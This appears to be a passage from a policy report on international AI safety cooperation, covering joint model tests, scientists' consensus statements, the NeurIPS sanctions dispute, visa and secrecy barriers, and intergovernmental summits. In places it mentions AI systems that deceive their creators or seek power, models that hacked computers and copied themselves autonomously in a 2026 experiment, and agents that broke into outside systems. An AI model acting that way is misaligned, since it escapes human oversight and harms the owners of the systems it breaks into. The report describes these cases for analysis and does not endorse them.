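Canada's institute recommends disclosing different amounts of information to different people. The public would learn how the testers built and checked a dangerous set of questions, and might also see some harmless examples. Vetted governments and other trusted bodies could see more, and the developer would get the details it needs to fix the model. The institute also wants testers to hold back some ordinary questions, because developers may train new models on published ones, which would make the test useless.

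This could work among allies, and the institute names members of the Network as suitable recipients for sensitive findings. It helps much less with a rival. Two governments could agree on how to design and grade a secret test without showing each other the questions, but each would have to accept the other's results without being able to check them.

### Who was missing

Neither the second exercise nor the third lists an American or Chinese participant. But the US, unlike China, is a member of the Network. It helped lead the pilot and hosted the San Diego meeting, and the third exercise used the American institute's version of one set of hacking puzzles.

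The exercises are therefore good evidence that friendly governments can collaborate on testing and that the same people will return and improve, but very weak evidence that rivals could do the same. The institutes also tested models that were already available, so no company had to let foreign officials examine an unreleased one.

For the same reason, outsiders can easily join in. The prompts from the second exercise are online, and anyone can download the two models. A Chinese laboratory could repeat the Mandarin test without needing permission and publish its grades next to the Network's. If the two sets of graders disagreed about an answer, each side would learn something about what the other means by "unsafe".

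## Joint statements by scientists

Chinese and American experts have been writing and signing documents about AI safety together since 2023, although no Chinese institute took part in the International Network's joint tests. Signing a document together shows less collaboration than running a joint test, but these documents are better evidence about whether experts in rival countries see the same dangers and want the same things done about them.

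### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are track-II meetings of senior scientists, mainly from China and Western countries. IDAIS lists four meetings so far, in Oxford (2023), Beijing and Venice (2024), and Shanghai (July 2025), and each produced a statement. The Shanghai participants included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

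The Oxford statement called for global action in general terms. In Beijing, the scientists proposed "red lines", including a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The Shanghai statement was about misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend.

The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), made more practical demands. The scientists asked governments to encourage safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and support independent research on verification. They also wanted frontier developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests that countries could bar developers that ignore global standards from their markets. Proposals like these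 would burden companies, so agreement on them means more than agreement that AI is dangerous. But the signatories had no power to carry them out.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* requires its experts to agree on evidence but not on policy. Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the report, and 96 experts produced the first edition in January 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *International AI Safety Report*. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text.

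This arrangement makes it harder for governments to soften a finding they dislike, but it also means a government's backing shows little about what that government believes. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. Bengio and colleagues' second edition still had contributors from American institutions, including Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who also convenes track-II dialogues.

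### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve until February 2029. The Secretary-General proposed the members and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favour, while the US and Paraguay voted against (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)).

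The panel assesses evidence and has no power to regulate. It published a 59-page preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment*, the main warning was that countries will not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and governance. The panel also wants stronger independent evaluation, because companies carry out many safety assessments on their own products (UN News, 2026).

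The panel's members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, as Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes. That may be why inequality is much more prominent in their report than in the IDAIS statements. But the UN also asked the panel to assess AI's opportunities, so its instructions may explain the difference as much as its membership does.

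### How the Singapore Consensus was written

The Singapore Consensus is a list of priorities for technical research on AI safety, and it has had two editions. The first, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), began as a draft by a committee of eight, who drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and earlier lists of priorities, including some from AI companies. More than 100 people from 11 countries then commented on the draft in writing and at a one-day meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025. Singapore AISI (2025) published the result 12 days later.

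*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated that text. The steering committee grew from eight people to 14, with all eight original members staying on, and the number from Chinese institutions rose from two to five. The writers sent a draft to the committee and to everyone attending a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, revised it over several rounds and published it in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part.

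The listed contributors attended and could comment, but they did not necessarily approve every sentence. They took part as individuals, so an engineer from Huawei did not commit the company to anything. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues do not report how many people supported each priority.

### From three areas to four

Song and colleagues sorted safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing safer systems, and controlling systems after release. Societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm that AI causes, was a short part of the third area, but the 2026 edition makes it a separate area.

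An example shows how the four areas differ. Suppose a model might help somebody make a dangerous virus. Risk assessment would test how much it helps a novice. Developers could remove the dangerous biology from its training data, and after release they could monitor for suspicious requests and block them. Resilience covers what happens if all of this fails. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders so that the attacker can't buy the materials.

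Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues made the change because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. They were especially worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards are easy to remove. They estimated that these models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, so a dangerous ability that one company keeps behind safeguards today could be available without them within a year.

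Part of the change is just reorganisation. Research on tracking AI-generated content and the spread of models was listed under control in 2025 and is now listed under resilience. A bigger addition is the section on infrastructure for AI agents, such as ways to identify an agent and trace what it did. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents and describes relevant rules in the US, China, Singapore and the EU.

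### What rivals might share

Both editions mark some research as an "area of mutual interest". In 2025 this meant work that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely. In 2026 it means work on which they have "minimal downside risks in collaborating", which is a weaker condition. In the earlier example of relative gains, the old definition required S − rT to be positive. The new one requires only that the rival's capability gain, T, and any other downsides be small, so a harmless but nearly useless project could meet it.

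The table gives the clearest cases in the 2026 edition.

| Area | Reason for sharing |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | Companies and governments already base major decisions on them |
| Filters for training data | They are easy to share, and no developer gains from training on weapons protocols or child sexual abuse material |
| Safety of open-weight models | The models cross borders, and no single developer can control them |
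| Verification built into hardware | Countries could check commitments without seeing trade secrets |
| Incident reporting | Competing aircraft makers already pool data on accidents |
| Protocols for AI agents | They work only if most of the industry adopts them |

This list is more optimistic than the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, who warned that work on checks inside chips could require sensitive knowledge of hardware. It also isn't independent support for those ratings, because Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite Bucknall's paper as a source for the idea of mutual interest and list Bucknall and his co-author Siddiqui as contributors.

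### Counting the contributors

The 2026 edition names 120 people, including the organisers and writers. The table sorts them by the type and home country of each person's first listed employer. It groups research institutes with universities.

| Home of employer | Government | University | Company | Non-profit or other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 33 |
| Singapore | 11 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
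| China | 2 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| Eight other countries | 5 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 23 |
| International or unclear | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 35 | 22 | 43 | 120 |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, Google DeepMind counts as British, although its owner is American. The count is 11 countries instead of the official 13, probably because some employers are hard to assign to one country and because people don't always live where their employer is based.

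The US, Singapore and China account for 87 of the 120 people. Britain has seven and Canada four, and no other country has more than three. No employer with a clear home country is in Africa or Latin America. So "13 countries" is accurate but makes the group sound more global than it was. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues acknowledge that the contributors, who drafted the text in English, came from only some parts of the world.

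The American group is also unusual in that nobody in it works for the US government and most work for non-profits. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence for now, has seven people on the list, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have six between them.

The most encouraging change is that five Chinese companies with no one on the 2025 list each have one person on the 2026 list: Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the smaller RealAI. DeepSeek has no one on either list.

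The list gives employers but not disciplines, so it doesn't show how many social scientists took part. They probably had a small role, because the Consensus covers only technical research and excludes policy research. But Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call for interdisciplinary work on how AI affects society, which they describe as greatly neglected.

### How much agreement is there?

Agreement among invited participants is weak evidence of how common their views are. If a country has 5,000 AI researchers and only one in fifty is seriously worried about losing control of AI, those 100 people could still fill a conference. The Singapore meeting had a broader mix than that, including companies that compete to build the most capable models, but people who think AI safety is a waste of time had little reason to attend.

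The documents also overlap too much in people and sources to count as independent confirmations of the same views. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and sits on the steering committee of the Consensus, which uses the report as a main source. Andrew Yao is on the same committee and attended the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities, but also say that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research. The 2026 edition has 13 main subsections, which cover most of the field. Agreeing that all of these subjects matter is much easier than agreeing on which ones should get less money. A better test of agreement would be to have each contributor independently divide 100 points among the subjects before the meeting, and then compare the Chinese and American results.

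Writing by consensus usually weakens the wording, because anyone who objects can ask for a qualification. The 2026 edition contains many qualifiers such as "often" and "potential", but one passage still warns that a major biological attack using AI may be possible "within months or years". Readers would need the earlier drafts to see what the writers took out.

Even with these limits, the Consensus is good evidence that people outside the West also worry about AI escaping human control. People from leading Chinese universities, a state-backed laboratory and large companies put their names to a document that treats this as an urgent research problem.

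Joint statements by scientists are much weaker evidence about governments than about scientists. Before a UN dialogue on AI in 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups chose safety. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, also thinks the United States and China perceive the risks differently. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he gives this as one reason he considers arms control the wrong model for AI at this stage.

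### Looking for effects

The clearest evidence that a statement had an effect would be a law, grant or company policy that cites it, or testimony from someone who took part in a decision it influenced. There is some testimony of this kind about Pugwash, but so far there is little evidence of either kind for the AI statements.

Funding is the most promising lead. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) welcomed "offers of funding" for research projects prioritised through the Consensus. She did not say who made the offers or how much they were worth.

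Singapore's government has also made proposals similar to those in the Consensus. At a forum on China in September 2026, one of its ministers, Tan Kiat How, called for countries to find common ground on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). In October the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot scheme in which countries would agree on categories of AI incident and exchange information about them securely. The scheme would include near misses, and Wong compared it to aviation, as the Consensus does (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

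The Consensus may have contributed to this, but Wong doesn't credit it in the quoted remarks, and there are other explanations. By then the public knew that AI agents had broken into outside systems, and the IDAIS scientists had already asked for incident reporting in 2024. Singapore's government could also have influenced the Consensus, because it organised the meeting and 11 of its officials are on the contributor list. Singapore has also proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, which goes well beyond a list of research topics (Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

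The IDAIS statements are also hard to connect to later events. The Venice statement asked governments to encourage safety institutes, but Britain and the US had announced theirs ten months earlier. The red lines in the Beijing statement have not stopped anyone from building more capable systems. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which language models hacked computers and copied themselves without human help. Whether that crossed a red line depends on how one defines autonomous replication. Two years after the Beijing statement, the Consensus still lists defining usable red lines as a research priority.

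Sceptics who see no change in companies' conduct can also find support in the Consensus. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but market incentives did not lead companies to act. More agreement among scientists would not have fixed that. Customers, courts or governments would have had to make companies use the methods they already had.

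### Trust and a shared vocabulary

Defenders of these meetings usually value them for reasons other than immediate policy changes. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, called the first Consensus "a promising sign" of shared commitment at a time of "geopolitical fragmentation" (Euronews, 2025). *Strengthening global AI Safety* calls it "a significant international milestone". Both judgements come from people close to the project. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, credits the UN panel's report with putting AI's unequal effects into "a shared scientific language" (United Nations).

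Graders in the joint tests had a lot of trouble agreeing on what counted as a refusal, so a shared vocabulary would be useful. Both editions of the Consensus include a glossary, which distinguishes, for example, validation (checking that a system meets people's needs) from verification (checking that it meets its specification). But Song and colleagues say their definitions only explain how they use each term and are not meant to replace anyone else's. The vocabulary will have been useful if Chinese and American institutes start using the same definitions in their tests.

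Trust is harder to measure, but if the meetings build it, participants should at least return. Of the 120 people on the 2026 list, 36 were also on the 2025 list. Only five of those 36 work for Chinese organisations, three at Tsinghua University and two at Concordia AI. New participants broaden the group, but so far the meetings have created lasting contact with very few people at Chinese organisations.

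Unofficial contact also has limits when governments control what happens next. At the discussion that China Daily covered, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on loss of control and on models that recognise when they are being tested, both priorities in the Consensus. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that official talks mattered because Chinese participants need a "green light from the top". On this view, scientists can prepare topics for official talks but can't start the talks on their own.

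## Cases of blocked contact, and exchange programmes

Two experts who agree about the dangers of AI still can't work together if one of them can't submit a paper, get a visa or discuss an employer's findings. Cases can show how a rule or habit keeps experts apart, but not how often this happens.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

A foundation in California runs NeurIPS, so the conference must obey American sanctions wherever it meets. On 23 March 2026 the foundation published its handbook for that December's meeting, held mainly in Sydney. The handbook explicitly tied submissions to sanctions for the first time, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to anyone representing a sanctioned organisation.

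The foundation linked to a search tool run by the US Treasury's sanctions office to show which organisations it meant. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow. The Chinese technology companies affected included Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference. The rule also appeared to bar those companies' collaborators, The Wire China reported, so a university researcher might have been unable to submit a paper because of one co-author.

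It isn't clear how many organisations the rule would have excluded. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* counts about 873 Chinese entities, but this is the number on the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list. That seems to be the narrower list NeurIPS later said it had meant, which is aimed at groups such as terrorists and drug traffickers.

On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional body, urged Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do academic work for it. Two researchers at the Chinese company Tencent turned down senior roles. Some people outside China protested too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review papers that year, although she had no tie to a sanctioned institution or country.

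On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science professionals, stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and redirected the money to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars" (*Statement*, 2026). It also stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements when researchers apply for its projects, but it still let Chinese academic societies evaluate the papers on their merits.

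NeurIPS apologised and replaced the link the same day, four days after publishing it. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers, and said the corrected policy matched its earlier practice and that of other international conferences. This explanation is believable, because the foundation depends on Chinese papers and had little to gain from banning more people than the law required. China overtook the US in papers presented at the 2025 meeting, according to one count cited by The Wire China.

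The corrected policy still excludes some researchers because of where they work. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers could at least say whether they had asked the Treasury for an exemption. Such a request might have a chance, because in 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from countries under embargo, including Iran and Cuba.

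### After the apology

NeurIPS withdrew its rule in four days and apologised, but CAST did not change its position. NeurIPS had no power over how Chinese institutions would treat people who took part in the conference. Its *Call For Papers 2026* set a 6 May deadline for full papers, so Chinese researchers had less than six weeks to decide what to do. One told The Wire China that the decision was difficult for him, partly because his collaborators in different regions and companies had different constraints. Another, who had previously helped manage the conference's reviewing, said many of his peers would not submit because they feared that it would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers.

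The boycott did not shrink the conference. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 papers in the main track and about 35,000 attendees. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, so the total rose by 49%. Neither source gives a breakdown by country for 2026, and the overall growth could have hidden a sharp fall in papers from China. Counting the affiliations on accepted papers would still miss the papers that authors never submitted.

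Some researchers at Chinese institutions took part. The programme for Sydney included an invited talk by Liu Tie-Yan, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. He is the first person employed by a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give such a talk at the main venue, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). 网易's *刚刚，NeurIPS 2026最佳论文出炉！* (2026) reports that a paper by researchers at an institute in Shenzhen and the University of Southern California was a runner-up for the best-paper award. These examples show that the boycott was incomplete, but not how many people joined it.

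Chinese researchers also kept going to other international conferences. ICLR, another of the three leading machine-learning conferences, met in Rio de Janeiro a month after the dispute. It had 1,804 participants from China, second only to the 2,375 from the US, though both figures may include people who attended online. Mainland Chinese institutions contributed about 44% of the papers from the conference's top 50 institutions, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), but ICLR had accepted those papers before the dispute began.

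Another case suggests that official disapproval has limited influence. Chinese researchers sent more than 4,000 papers to the August 2026 meeting of IJCAI, a large general AI conference, in Bremen. They made up over 60% of all submissions, even though the China Computer Federation had recently moved the conference from its A list to its B list. Chinese universities use these ratings in promotions. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* concludes that people may overestimate how much the ratings affect where researchers submit. But without the previous year's figure, it's impossible to tell whether the downgrade deterred some researchers. A lower rating is also a milder form of disapproval than a call for a boycott.

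The dispute may have more effect on where Chinese researchers publish in future. One of those involved told The Wire China that CAST and other national bodies soon approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making the conferences more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that researchers could not always "tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". Strong Chinese conferences would be good for Chinese science, but if foreigners rarely attend them, safety researchers in the two countries will have fewer chances to meet.

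### Visas and where conferences meet

Researchers who face no sanctions may still be unable to travel. At IJCAI in Bremen, 669 people registered from China and 667 from Germany, each about 26% of the total. A reporter from 雷峰网 saw far fewer than 669 Chinese participants there. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, said this was largely because some visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou were very strict and had refused many applicants. The organisers counted registrations, not arrivals, so their figures don't show how many people missed the meeting or what share of applicants the consulate refused.

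In 2019 the BBC reported that Canada had refused visas to more than a dozen African AI researchers who hoped to attend NeurIPS in Vancouver. Canada had no particular quarrel with the applicants' governments, so political rivalry is not the only reason researchers can't meet. Visa officers often refuse people they think might not go home, and a young researcher from a poor country may find it hard to prove that they will.

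There doesn't seem to be an overall figure for how often AI researchers from Africa or Asia are refused visas. The US State Department publishes refusal rates for visitor visas by nationality but not by profession. Even an accurate rate would leave out people who never apply. Roudi, who is Iranian, has never been to NeurIPS, partly because Iranians have to spend so long applying for an American visa. He told The Transmitter he didn't think any conference was worth it.

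Conference organisers can respond by moving. ICLR has met in Kigali, Vienna, Singapore and Rio since 2023. The table gives its own attendance figures.

| Year | Place | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Online | 5,200 | 81 |
| 2023 | Kigali | 3,758 | 73 |
| 2024 | Vienna | 6,533 | 79 |
| 2025 | Singapore | 11,137 | 85 |
| 2026 | Rio de Janeiro | 9,954 | 80 |

The number of countries barely changed, even in 2022, when nobody needed a visa. But this is a crude measure, because a country counts the same whether it sends one person or a thousand. Moving the meeting probably does more to change how many people come from the host region. Brazil had 377 participants in Rio, more than Canada, although few of the best-known AI laboratories are Brazilian. Kigali had the smallest attendance of the five years, which suggests that a venue easier for Africans may be less convenient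 for others, though the field was also smaller then.

NeurIPS has tried meeting in several cities at once, using San Diego and Mexico City in 2025, then Sydney, Atlanta and Paris in 2026. NeurIPS (2026) says its main goal in allocating places was fair access for people around the world. Each accepted paper came with one guaranteed place for its presenting author, who could state a preferred city. If a city was full, the organisers used a random process that took need and preference into account. An author who couldn't enter the US could therefore ask for Sydney or Paris, but had no guarantee of getting either.

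Splitting a conference also separates the people who attend. A safety researcher in Atlanta won't run into a Chinese colleague in Sydney, and unplanned meetings like that are one of the main reasons to hold a conference in person. A foreign venue doesn't affect sanctions either, because an American foundation has to follow American law in Sydney too, which is why some of the protesters wanted the foundation itself to leave the US.

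### Research security rules

Governments and universities set research security rules to stop sensitive knowledge from reaching a rival state through research ties. A 2021 US presidential memorandum called for research security programmes at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding. The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to counter economic espionage, but it ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage, according to The Wire China.

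Researchers say these policies discourage even legal work. Ren Mengye of New York University, who was a communications chair for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said his department now finds it very hard to get any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. He thought everyone "tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side".

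The incentives make overreaction likely. A university gains a paper or two if an official approves a harmless project with a Chinese laboratory, but it could lose far more if the project later attracts federal investigators. Officials so have reason to refuse doubtful cases, and vague rules make more cases doubtful. A precise list of forbidden partners and subjects would reduce this problem, as long as people refer to the right list.

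These accounts probably exaggerate how far contact has fallen. Ren said he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, but Knight found more than 100 joint papers at the conference he helped to run. Someone at one university sees only a small part of the field. There are also good reasons for the rules, because a visiting researcher can learn techniques that would help a rival's army or intelligence agencies. It is hard to exclude projects that carry this risk without also frightening people away from work such as a joint test of whether chatbots give safe answers in Mandarin.

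China also restricts contact. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the US. In 2026 they barred two executives of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Regulators were examining whether Meta's $2 billion purchase of the company had broken investment rules. The case concerned a business deal rather than research, but it might still make a Chinese engineer wary of accepting an invitation to a safety workshop abroad.

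### Company secrecy and competition law

Universities and companies in the same country can also find it hard to work together, because researchers need to publish and companies want to protect their methods. If a company insists on approving every paper, a doctoral student could spend two years on results that she can't put in her thesis. One compromise is to let the company delay publication for a fixed period and remove trade secrets, but not block findings it dislikes. This works only if both sides agree in advance on what counts as a trade secret.

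Companies face a different obstacle to cooperation, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

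A company can normally decide on its own to delay releasing a model. Companies take a legal risk when they decide this together, because customers may then get a worse product than competition would have given them. The law therefore conflicts directly with the theory of racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies avoid disaster when each holds back in response to the other's restraint. This would be easier if they could announce their intentions to each other, but the subscribers treated public statements supporting a slowdown as evidence of collusion.

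The lawsuit might fail and still discourage cooperation, because a company lawyer who has to approve a joint workshop will consider the cost of being sued as well as the chance of losing. But much safety work should be easier to defend than an agreed slowdown. If two companies share a method for testing whether models help people make biological weapons, they have not agreed to delay anything, and customers benefit if the test works.

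Regulators could help by explaining what they allow. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition-law experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. An exemption would protect more kinds of cooperation, but companies could abuse it by calling an ordinary cartel a safety measure. Guidance carries less of this risk, but it would bind only the regulators who issued it and might not prevent a private lawsuit like this one. Even with American guidance, a joint project with a European company would still be subject to European competition law.

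### When a government asks for secrecy

Governments sometimes want to keep secret a discovery that researchers would normally publish. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects things like bank payments and private messages, and told the government about them.

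The companies replied publicly on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports disclosing such discoveries carefully but disagrees with slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause by two American companies would give everyone else time to find the same weaknesses, while the people who could repair them would not know about them.

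Careful disclosure usually means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. This is fairly simple when one company owns the faulty software. But banks, governments and phone makers all over the world use the same cryptographic methods, so warning everyone who needs to act would mean telling many foreigners, some in rival countries. The NSA also has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret for longer than defenders would like, because its job includes breaking foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. On the other hand, a weakness with no known repair is dangerous to publish, and outsiders can't judge how serious these weaknesses are.

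This was a dispute about cryptography, but a safety institute could easily face the same choice. Suppose its testers discover a reliable way to make widely used models explain how to produce a nerve agent. Developers in other countries would need to know so that they can fix their models, and their governments may need to know too. If the institute's government classifies the method, the testers could go to prison for telling them.

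### Exchange programmes and fellowships

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommended exchanges for young researchers in 2020, and a few months in another laboratory could plausibly help with some of these problems. A guest from a university can learn why a company's engineers treat one result as secret and another as harmless. People who know each other also find it easier to raise a small disagreement before it becomes public. But an exchange can't remove legal barriers. The visitor still needs a visa, and visitors from rival countries are among the main targets of research security rules.

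There is good evidence from outside AI that brief contact can start joint work. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned medical researchers at Harvard to 90-minute sessions where they told each other about their work. Being in the same session made two researchers 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. Because assignment was random, the sessions must have caused most or all of the difference. But joint applications were still very rare, rising from 0.16% to 0.28% of pairs. These researchers also already worked in the same city and faced no political obstacles.

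Several AI safety fellowships bring people together for longer. MATS, in Berkeley, matches early-career researchers with experienced mentors for a few months. It covers living costs and provides workspace and computing power, so each place probably costs tens of thousands of dollars. It accepts people from many countries, but it aims to train safety researchers, not to build ties between national research communities.

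The best available outcome data come from programmes' own surveys. In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four rounds. A little under half replied, and nearly eight in ten of those said they were working on alignment. That is encouraging, but people with successful careers may have been more likely to reply, and many of the fellows would probably have gone into the field anyway. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone later worked with someone from another country.

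Fellowships that cross disciplines mostly bring people into AI safety from other fields. PIBBSS, for example, started a summer programme in 2022 that pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, ecology and philosophy with mentors in AI safety. Far fewer seem to send safety researchers into other fields. A safety researcher who spent three months with a team that audits hiring software would learn how ethics researchers collect evidence, but she would have to explain to her employer why she had produced no safety papers in that time.

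Governments can also lend each other staff. In April 2024 the British and American safety institutes said they would explore exchanging staff. Neither appears to have published how many people moved or what they achieved. Secondments have an advantage over academic exchanges because the visitor may be able to see unreleased models and sensitive tests. For the same reason, they are realistic mainly between close allies.

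Politicians can easily cancel exchanges between rival countries. In July 2020 President Trump ended the Fulbright programme, a long-running American scholarship scheme, for mainland China and Hong Kong. The earlier exchange between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories had also ended amid a political scandal. If a third country such as Singapore hosted researchers from both sides, they would not need each other's visas, but their own governments could still stop them from going. Such a programme would have the best chance with work that reveals little, such as writing a shared definition of an AI incident or grading answers in several languages.

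No published study seems to have compared people accepted by an AI safety fellowship with similar people it rejected, or tracked a fellowship's international partnerships for several years. Without a comparison group, a cost estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose an exchange programme takes 20 researchers at $40,000 each, and three years later 12 of them are working with someone abroad. That is $800,000, or about $67,000 per collaboration. But if 8 of the 20 best applicants it rejected are also working with someone abroad, the programme probably caused only about four extra collaborations, at $200,000 each.

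## Cases of cooperation between governments

Governments can cancel an exchange or refuse a visa, but they can also order joint work, as the US and the Soviet Union did when they measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988. Since 2023, governments have made three main efforts to cooperate on AI safety: a series of summits, the International Network of safety institutes, and direct talks between the US and China.

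| | Summits | International Network | US-China talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Dozens of governments, including the US and China, plus companies | Nine countries and the European Union, including the US but not China | The US and China |
| What they promised | Shared aims, and voluntary commitments by companies | Joint research, testing and guidance | Human control of nuclear weapons, regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents |
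| What they have done | Commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* and launched the Network | Run three joint tests and published detailed guidance | Held several meetings |
| What held them back | New hosts with new priorities, and no binding promises | No power over companies, and less political support for "safety" | Distrust, and competition over chips |

Most public information about these efforts comes from the governments themselves, which choose what to publish and seldom fully explain their refusals. It is therefore easier to establish which governments refused to sign a text than why they refused.

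### The summits

Britain held an AI Safety Summit, South Korea an AI Seoul Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. The table shows who signed the main text at each summit. None of these texts is binding.

| Summit | Signatories | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the European Union | Signed | Did not sign |
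| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |

The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed it alongside richer countries, as did both the US and China. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of mostly Western governments, including the US but not China, agreed with leading companies on concrete plans to test new models before release.

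At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union named innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety, and agreed to link their safety institutes. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid them. The Chinese government attended the ministers' meeting but didn't sign the resulting statement. The ministers who signed wanted to define thresholds for severe risks from AI models by the next summit, in Paris, but the text from that summit contained none.

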